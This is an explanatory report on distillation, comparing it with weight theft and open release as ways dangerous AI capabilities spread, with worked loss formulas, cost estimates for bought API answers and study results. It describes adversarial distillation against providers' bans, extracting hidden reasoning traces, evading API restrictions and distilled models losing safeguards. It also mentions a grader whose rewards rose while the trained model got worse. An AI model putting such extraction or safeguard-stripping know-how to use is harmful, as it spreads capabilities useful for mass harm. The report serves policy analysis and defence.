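# Distillation as a route for dangerous AI capabilities, compared with theft of model weights and open publication

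## What can spread, and who receives it

Distillation is training a weaker AI model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student picks up part of the teacher's ability without repeating the long and costly training behind it. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, mostly to get smaller versions that are cheaper to run. An outsider can do it too, by buying access to a model and keeping its answers. This is called adversarial distillation when the provider forbids that use or has tried to block it.

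Some models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry or cyberattack. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people who did not have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns that distillation can speed up proliferation even when the teacher's owner keeps the model closed. It also notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can help other models catch up with the most advanced ones but cannot directly push those any further.

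Someone can also catch up by stealing a finished model, using one that its developer has published, or learning from published research on how to build such models. What spreads depends on the route, and understanding why requires a rough idea of what a model is.

### How developers build a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes information through many layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, and training adjusts these strengths when the network makes mistakes. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model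 is probably several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and it acquires its broad store of facts and patterns by learning to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it good worked answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for good responses of its own (reinforcement learning). Human raters may judge the responses, or an automatic check may do so in mathematics and programming. Much recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models write out their steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Building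 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training and post-training depend on each other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model with better pre-training can make use of more advanced post-training. This matters for distillation because the teacher's answers are used to train an existing model. Two distillers who train on identical answers might end up with quite different students if one started from a much better model.

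### What a customer sees, and what safeguards do

Most customers don't have access to the weights. They send prompts through an API (application programming interface), and the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns text. A company that distills its own model can also use the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how outsiders often have only the outputs. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies typically also hide the model's full reasoning trace, though distillers try hard to extract it.

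The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't monitor that use or intervene in it.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harm. Refusal training, which is part of post-training, teaches the model to decline requests such as one for help with growing a pathogen, and that tendency is then in the weights. Other safeguards are outside the model. Separate programs filter prompts and answers, and providers monitor accounts for signs of misuse and cut off offenders. Users can still get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become more difficult. Developers still rely on these safeguards. In 2025, several released new models with additional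 ones because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Whether a safeguard spreads with a model depends on whether it is built into the weights. A stolen or downloaded copy includes the refusal training, which its new holder can remove with some further training, but not the filters or monitoring. The outcome is harder to predict with distillation, because the student is a different model and may or may not have learned the teacher's tendency to refuse.

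### Four things that can leave a laboratory

Toner divides an AI company's secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. She made that list for a hearing on intellectual property theft, so it needs some changes to cover proliferation. Hardware comes off the list because a chip holds no dangerous capability of its own, though it limits who can use everything else. The data that matters most for distillation is the model's own answers. Dangerous science must be added, since no AI company owns it and the original list leaves it out. The revised list has four items: weights, answers, training methods, and dangerous scientific knowledge.

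Companies guard model weights more closely than anything else. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model's full capability at once, without needing a research team, months of work or a training budget. Weights can spread through theft or open release. A thief may keep the copy private, but anyone can download openly released weights.

Providers sell their models' answers every day. A single harmful answer can be dangerous, but that is ordinary misuse, and the supply stops when the provider closes the account. Distillation uses many answers to give a lasting ability to a model that the distiller controls. Toner is firm that nobody can copy a whole model this way. The answers serve as training data that lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model.

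Training methods, or algorithmic insight, include the design of the network, the sequence of training steps and know-how about what works. A secret of this kind may fit into a single sentence, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. Methods can also be stolen. Toner recalls that an intruder took information of this sort from OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023. Laboratories also publish some of their methods. A method makes the recipient's next training run cheaper or better but doesn't provide a model to run, so it helps only someone who can afford a training run.

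Dangerous scientific knowledge differs from the other items on the list because much of it was never the laboratory's secret. It spreads mainly through publication in journals, long before any AI company is involved, and models absorb it from their training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows how far this knowledge can be separated from the rest of a model. The researchers filtered text on dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) out of the training data, then pre-trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked the targeted biothreat knowledge and did no worse on unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text. However, they could still use such information when it was supplied from outside the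 model.

These models are small compared with today's most capable ones, so the result may not fully carry over. Still, it suggests that general skill and specific dangerous facts can spread separately. A student model could learn much of the teacher's reasoning but few of its facts about pathogens, and its user might then find the missing facts in a library.

### Who is on the receiving end

How much this matters depends on who receives it. A rival laboratory, or a state that backs one, has large numbers of advanced chips, engineers who can run a full training pipeline, and usually a good model already, so it can use everything on the list, including methods. It is also best placed to distill in bulk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, maintains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a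 paper from the think tank IAPS, cites that statement in arguing that export controls on chips also constrain distillation. Anthropic has consistently supported such controls, so its claim suits its position, but the claim is plausible for campaigns that involve millions of exchanges.

This argument is less convincing for small jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. A handful of competent programmers with some money and rented computers could do that. They could not pre-train a frontier model, and a stolen training method would be nearly useless to them because they lack the computing power to apply it. But they can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on answers they have bought. They could perhaps also run stolen weights, if somebody passed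 them on and they found enough hardware. Some such groups might have laboratory training and need help only with particular obstacles.

A lone novice has none of this, but can type a question or use a finished model that somebody else has distilled and put online. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that foreign rivals can use distillation to speed up their own AI programs, and that when a distilled model is openly available, malicious actors of all kinds can exploit it without safeguards getting in their way. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distill from the resulting model.

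What a novice could then do varies by field. Meserole reports that fairly unsophisticated criminals already make money from AI-generated ransomware. The picture is less clear in biology, where a would-be attacker must also obtain and handle materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back.

### Rivalry is a separate question

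Public argument about distillation has mostly concerned rival laboratories, nearly always Chinese ones. Anthropic made accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in response, and a day later the White House science office released a memorandum on the subject, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Associated Press story that PBS published as *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) linked the memorandum to a narrowing American lead in AI. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorized extraction for the benefit of a foreign adversary or of entities under its jurisdiction or direction. That definition excludes an American extremist group that trains a model on forbidden answers for its own purposes.

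Michael Kratsios, who signed the White House memorandum, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). In the same sentence, he objected that they could undo the mechanisms that keep models ideologically neutral. Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and Meserole all warn that distilled models tend to lose their teachers' safeguards. These warnings are hardly independent, since Anthropic belongs to the Forum and Meserole runs it, and none of the three sources provides a measurement.

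Dangerous capabilities can easily spread without much commercial loss, or fail to spread despite a large one. A company that copies a competitor's skill at office work may take much of its revenue without making anyone better able to release a pathogen. If a few thousand strangers became modestly better at troubleshooting virology experiments, that would hardly affect any company's market share. A state that already employs weapons scientists might benefit greatly from a copied model while learning little new about weapons.

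### Five questions to ask of every route

One way to compare theft, distillation and publication as routes of proliferation is by how much capability each transfers. Stolen weights transfer all of it, while a student model acquires only part. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank their models, can overstate that part. According to ASIS International, even the White House memorandum describes products that appear comparable only on select benchmarks.

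A route may also require the recipient to already have chips, engineers, a decent model to start from or, in biology, a working laboratory. The more it requires, the fewer people can use it directly, though anyone who completes it can pass the product on to people who could not.

The routes also differ in speed. Model weights can be copied as fast as the connection allows. A distiller has to collect answers and then train on them, and a published method gives no one the capability until someone uses it in a training run. Defenders can use the delay to repair vulnerable software, for instance, but only if they know that the capability is coming.

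The fourth question is whether safeguards spread with the capabilities. This is a separate question for refusal training and for the filters and monitoring outside the model.

The last question is whether anyone can notice the transfer or undo it. A provider can see the traffic on its own API and close accounts, but it cannot change or withdraw a student model that someone has already trained. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer cannot detect the theft from a missing file. An open release is public immediately, and the developer cannot recall it.

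## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation began as a way to cut running costs. Engineers could get better predictions by training many networks on the same data and averaging their outputs, but such an ensemble was often too slow and expensive to offer to many users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a way to transfer what a large system had learned to one small network. The method needs more information than a customer gets through an API, so outsiders mostly use a simpler version.

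### Learning from probabilities

Take a network that sorts photographs into categories. For each photograph it computes a raw score for every category, known as a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit for category i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so the most likely category loses some of its share to the others, but the order of the categories stays the same.

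Ordinary training uses only the correct label. If a photograph shows a BMW, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "BMW". The penalty does not depend on how the network divided the remaining probability among the wrong categories. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this division is informative. A good network gives a BMW very little chance of being a garbage truck, but many times more chance than of being a carrot, because it has learned which things look alike.

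An invented example shows how this helps a student. Suppose that, for a photograph of a BMW, the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and at temperature 4 they are 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%. Suppose also that two students both give "BMW" 99.75% at temperature 1, but the first splits the rest evenly between truck and carrot, while the second splits it as the teacher does. Both have a penalty of 0.0025 against the correct label, so training on the label alone would not favor either. Against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4, the first student's penalty is 0.710 and the second's is 0.680, the lowest possible. Training on those probabilities therefore pushes the first student to treat trucks as more like cars than carrots are, even though the photograph shows neither a truck nor a carrot.

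The full loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, combines the two penalties:

L = α · H(true label, student at temperature 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(teacher at temperature T, student at temperature T)

H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. α sets the weight on the true label, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when this was considerably lower than the weight on the teacher's probabilities. Raising T shrinks the training signal from the teacher's probabilities roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Once trained, the student runs at temperature 1.

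"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the images used to train the student. The student then did badly on 3s, mostly because it chose that answer too rarely. After the single number that caused this was adjusted, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The adjustment was chosen using the test images, which inflates the result somewhat. But since the student had never been trained on an image of a 3, it must have learned the shape from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

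### When only text comes back

At each step of writing an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. A company that distills its own model can record all of these probabilities at every step and use the loss above. The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorized distillers sometimes also train the student on the teacher's inner activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer.

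In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI concludes that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, because providers don't expose the necessary information. A provider could supply some of this information by returning the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The student would still have to divide text into the same tokens as the teacher, or the distiller would have to do extra work to match the two models' lists of tokens. These obstacles don't protect an open-weight teacher, since anyone who downloads it can read all its probabilities.

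With text alone, the distiller trains the student to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt asks which gas makes bread rise, and the teacher answers "Carbon dioxide". Treat each word as one token. At first the student gives "Carbon" a probability of 0.5 and, having read "Carbon", gives "dioxide" 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise both probabilities, and by the time they reach 0.9 and 0.95 the loss is down to 0.16.

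This again trains the student on one label at a time. The teacher may have given "Carbon" a probability of 60% and "Yeast" 30%, since an answer beginning "Yeast releases" would also have been good, but the student is trained only on the word that came out. The distiller could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each first word appears. That gets expensive, because measuring the probability of a word that comes up once in a thousand answers takes thousands of paid answers.

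Long answers make up for some of the loss. A worked solution might contain 6,000 tokens, compared with a single label for a photograph, and each token shows what a strong model writes after everything that came before. If the solution includes checking a result and correcting it, the student learns to write that too. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such reasoning traces in making its open-weight model R1, although they came from an earlier version of the same model. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, takes this stage as evidence that limited fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

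A weakness of imitation is that the student learns by continuing the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, including any mistakes. The teacher's answers may never have shown it how to recover from those mistakes. Developers address this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a teacher can play a different role.

### Uses for a teacher

Toner distinguishes the 2015 technique, designed for image and speech recognition, from the now common practice of using one model to generate training data for another. Data generated this way is called synthetic data, which Lambert thinks is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. Both names cover several uses of a teacher model, at different points in the student's training.

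The distiller sends prompts to the teacher model, stores the responses and fine-tunes the student model on the prompt-response pairs. CNAS points out that distillers can also use generated text earlier, in pre-training.

**Writing reasoning traces.** The Frontier Model Forum describes distillers prompting a teacher model to solve a hard problem and set out its reasoning, so that they can store the problem, reasoning and answer together. A distiller can also submit flawed reasoning and ask the teacher to criticise and improve it. DeepSeek did something similar with its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, write out a chain of thought before answering certain non-mathematical questions, and that human annotators then checked the outputs. Outsiders have more difficulty collecting reasoning this way when a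 model's traces are hidden.

**Cleaning data.** A strong model can find duplicates, poor writing and subtle errors in text that the distiller already has. Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this sort, in which a model processes many tokens to produce a few good ones. A large volume of traffic may therefore yield only a small training set.

A teacher model can write new exercises and scenarios for the student model to practise on. The Forum also describes a scheme in which the distiller gives both models the same prompts and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their responses apart. The distiller then rewards the student for responses that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

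**Grading.** A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is most useful when a simple automatic check can't. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact, which only a highly capable model could judge. When DeepSeek selected worked solutions for its training set, it used V3 to judge some problems that its rules could not mark, giving it both the reference answer and the model's attempt. DeepSeek also had V3 compare pairs of responses for helpfulness, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a separate grading model. An outsider could buy such judgments and use them to train a grading model of its own.

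#### How grades become training

DeepSeek's method shows what happens to the grades. The student makes several attempts at one question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how far each reward is from the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens in the correct attempts and less likely to write those in the wrong ones. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing about how to solve that question.

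This is why the two kinds of training work well together. Bought answers can bring a student from never solving a kind of problem to solving it occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. For the same reason, a strong base model gains more from reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI notes, its early attempts earn rewards more often.

A teacher cannot make the student's attempts for it, because in reinforcement learning the student has to learn from text it writes itself. Lambert says that generating this text takes up most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. He considers this an important limit on distillation, since the best models now depend on reinforcement learning at scale. Grades bought from another model can also mislead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in one case the rewards from a model-based grader kept rising while the model being trained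 got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek used preference rewards of that kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

### What the distiller has to supply

The base model is usually the most valuable thing a distiller brings. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning set it later used to teach V3 reasoning contained only a few billion, less than a two-thousandth as many. Epoch AI judges that having a good, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty in making R1.

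A distiller can start from an existing open-weight model instead of building one. DeepSeek used the same fine-tuning set to train six smaller students, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, starting from open-weight models in Meta's Llama family and the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An outsider can train an open-weight model on bought answers in the same way.

The computing power needed depends on how much of the training the distiller attempts. Epoch AI puts the cost of pre-training V3 at about $5.3 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. Passing 6.4 billion tokens through the same model twice takes roughly a thousandth as much computation, or around $5,000 if the chips run equally efficiently. The distiller still needs a cluster that can train a model with 671 billion weights, and will probably also pay for failed attempts. Reinforcement learning costs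 more. DeepSeek reports spending $202,000 on the chips for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Prompts determine which of the teacher's abilities the student can learn, and CNAS stresses that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. About three quarters of the 804,745 samples in DeepSeek's set were mathematics or code, while only 10,124, just over 1%, were in the category for other science and technical subjects. A group that wanted help with virology could not simply reuse a list of prompts like that one. It would need people who knew which questions to ask, and some way to recognise wrong answers. DeepSeek could sample several responses to each reasoning problem and keep only the correct ones, which is much easier in mathematics than in laboratory biology.

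Distillation also takes skill. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases where training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse because of subtle interactions in the data, so he regards distillation as a research problem. Some of the know-how is public. For example, DeepSeek's paper gives the settings for each of its students, including a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times higher for the smallest than for the largest. A distiller with a different teacher and base model would have to find out which settings still worked.

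#### Why this does not copy the whole model

One might object to Toner's claim that distillation cannot copy a whole model, because a student can have its teacher's knowledge without its weights. Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the weights that produce it. A student that gave the same output as its teacher for every possible input would be a perfect copy for any practical purpose.

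A distiller buys answers only to the questions it thought to ask, which are a small fraction of all possible inputs. On everything else, the student has to generalise from those answers or fall back on what its base model had already learned, and the distiller has no direct way to see what those answers leave out. The teacher's training data, practice tasks and methods stay with its developer.

R1-Zero was trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A developer with a strong enough base model could evidently reach much of this ability without a teacher, which supports Toner's view that distillation is one of several things driving Chinese progress and perhaps not the main one.

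Her argument is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities than about intellectual property. Someone who wants help with a single kind of attack doesn't need most of the teacher's abilities, so a partial copy would be enough if it included the ones useful for that attack.

### What the answers cost

The size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning set gives a rough idea of what a large purchase of model answers would cost. Epoch AI estimated the set at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming around 8,000 tokens for each of about 800,000 samples, and CNAS uses the same estimate. That figure appears too high, because DeepSeek's table gives an average of 5,355 tokens per sample, or about 4.3 billion in total.

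Two of the leading models of November 2026 have the same list price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same figures. At that rate, 6.4 billion tokens of answers cost $256,000. The 800,000 prompts would add only $3,200 if each had 500 tokens.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a price comparison, lists two cheaper options: a half-price batch rate for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's smaller model, Sol, at $10 per million output tokens.

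| Teacher and rate | Price per million output tokens | 6.4 billion tokens | 4.3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, list price | $40 | $256,000 | $172,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, batch rate | $20 | $128,000 | $86,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, list price | $10 | $64,000 | $43,000 |

Sol might be good enough for many purposes. OpenAI claims that it comes within half a point of Astra on one programming benchmark.

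The real bill could easily be larger. A distiller who threw away three of every four answers would pay about $1 million at the full list price for 6.4 billion usable tokens. Those answers would also differ from DeepSeek's set, much of which consisted of full reasoning traces. The calculation also assumes that the provider keeps serving the customer.

DeepSeek itself spent far less on its data because it generated the material with its own models. It reports using about $10,000 of chip time to create the set, and $294,000 for all the training stages from V3 to R1. A laboratory in that position might buy another model's answers because the teacher is better than anything it has, or because it is short of chips, but not to save money on generating text. Lambert emphasises the shortage of chips. An API lets a laboratory use somebody else's computing power, paying for it as needed, and he thinks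 that evading a ban on API access is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

A small group could use a set of 1,000 examples, the size that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions. If each example had 8,000 tokens, the set would contain 8 million tokens and cost $320 at $40 per million tokens.

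## How much ability the student gains

A student's test score does not by itself show how much the student learned from its teacher, because the base model may already have been able to do much of the test. Gap recovered corrects for this. It is the share of the distance between the base model's score and the teacher's that the student closes:

gap recovered = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

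Suppose a base model scores 40% on a test and the teacher scores 80%. After training on the teacher's answers, the student scores 70%. It has gained 30 of the 40 points that separated the base model from the teacher, so the gap recovered is 75%. The figure is negative if the student ends up worse than its base model and above 100% if it beats its teacher.

Gap recovered describes performance on one test only. It becomes unreliable when the base and the teacher score nearly the same, because a one-point change in any score then changes it a lot. It also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the effects of anything else the distiller did to the base model, including reinforcement learning. Few papers report gap recovered, but readers can calculate it from the base, teacher and student scores.

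### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, in sizes from 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online.

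The students did no better than their base models on automatic tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about things covered in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20, ChatGPT scored 31 and the student scored 15, so the student recovered −45% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Yet crowd workers who compared answers without knowing which model had written them rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

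The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time and the student 81%. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it wrote a list 83% of the time, so the student closed 97% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on this measure. The students also wrote in ChatGPT's authoritative tone, and raters who didn't check the facts were easily misled.

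Imitation worked much better when the goal was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, starting from ten examples. The 13-billion-weight student trained on these scored 27 on that benchmark, closing 64% of its gap with ChatGPT. The 7-billion-weight student rose from 17 to 22, closing 36% of its gap. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

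### Learning from worked reasoning

Those students had learned from ordinary chat answers. OpenAI released the first commercial reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and distillers could then try to collect long worked solutions. A few months later, DeepSeek published a direct comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation. It trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on 800,000 samples from R1 without reinforcement learning.

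| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on R1's samples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy beat the model trained with reinforcement learning on every test, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding reinforcement learning to the copy could have improved it substantially. But this comparison used only one way of running reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger run on the same base model beat distillation, while another run did worse than distillation.

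DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include the base model's scores. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B is a reasonable stand-in, and it scored 26.7% on AIME, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. Measured from those scores, the student closed about 86% of the gap to its teacher on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. If the raw base model was weaker than the stand-in, the true figures are a little higher. The GPQA Diamond result may be the lowest because that test depends more on knowing facts, which a training set of mostly mathematics and code would do little to teach.

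Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the stand-in's scores in *s1*. They used the same model as a base and got a large improvement from 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and solution for each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

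Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 8, the student 15 and Gemini 18, so the student closed 70% of the gap. With so few problems, one more correct answer would have made it 80%. The researchers raised the student's score to 17, or 90% of the gap, with budget forcing, which stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that longer reasoning appeared to help such models largely because it was compared with reasoning that had been cut short. The 15 problems solved without budget forcing are therefore a better guide to what the training achieved.

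The model that Muennighoff and colleagues used as a grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. A student that improves this much on such data has probably learned more about how to work through a long problem than about any particular mathematics. Students trained on 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways, such as at random, scored around 30% worse on AIME on average, and training on the whole pool brought no substantial gain. But the distiller had to request 59,000 answers to choose the best 1,000, so a provider might notice many more requests than the size of the final set suggests.

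Results with more recent teachers are similar. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the base model scored 0.8%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised the score to 3.4%, and training on traces raised it to between 51.8% and 54.8%, depending on the teacher.

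A base score so close to zero suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the required form. But learning the form can't account for most of the gain, because the student trained only on final answers could have learned it too. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the best student trained on traces scored only 16.3%, compared with 11.3% for training on final answers alone. Even if the teachers were perfect on both tests, the best students closed about 54% of the gap between the untrained model and its teacher on GSM8K and 15% on MATH.

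### What the gain is worth in computing power

Another measure of distillation is how much computing power it saves a developer who wants to reach a given score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applied this measure to the students that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5 models. Distillation reduced the pre-training computation needed for a given score several times over on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes such a large difference between the tests as suspicious.

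Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek reports fine-tuning them on generated samples. That makes the results more relevant to adversarial distillation than Epoch AI's description suggests.

Smaller students also did worse. Between the 32-billion-weight and 1.5-billion-weight versions, scores fell from 94.3% to 83.9% on MATH-500, from 72.6% to 28.9% on AIME and from 62.1% to 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The smallest student could still do a good deal of mathematics, but its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA has four options per question.

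Evidence on broader ability is limited. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers did not rely on distillation alone, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens in that case. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

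Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed by several times for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. It doubts that this saving would fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI did together.

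### Why the experiments differ so much

The share of the gap that students recovered in these experiments ranges from below zero to around 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the base models. Qwen2.5-32B already solved 84% of MATH-500 before training on Gemini's traces, so it had far more mathematics to draw on than LLaMA did in 2023.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) shows that the same method can produce very different results depending on the base model. After fine-tuning on full traces, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH. Llama-3.2-3B has twice as many weights but scored 57.7% and 15.4%, so size alone is evidently a poor measure of a base model.

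In the same study, training on final answers without reasoning traces lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K to 6.1% and Llama-3.2-3B's to 5.2%. The effect was smaller in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), where a student learned to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding and filling in the right form. The student succeeded at 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and at 33.6% when the data contained only the actions. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 250 characters lowered the success rate to 26.8%, which was worse than leaving the reasoning out, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

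Reasoning traces also help explain why imitation seemed so superficial in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. Copying the tone of a chat answer doesn't improve a student's score on a test of facts. But in mathematics, the form of an answer can include working through the problem and checking the result, and a student that copies those habits can solve more problems with the knowledge it has.

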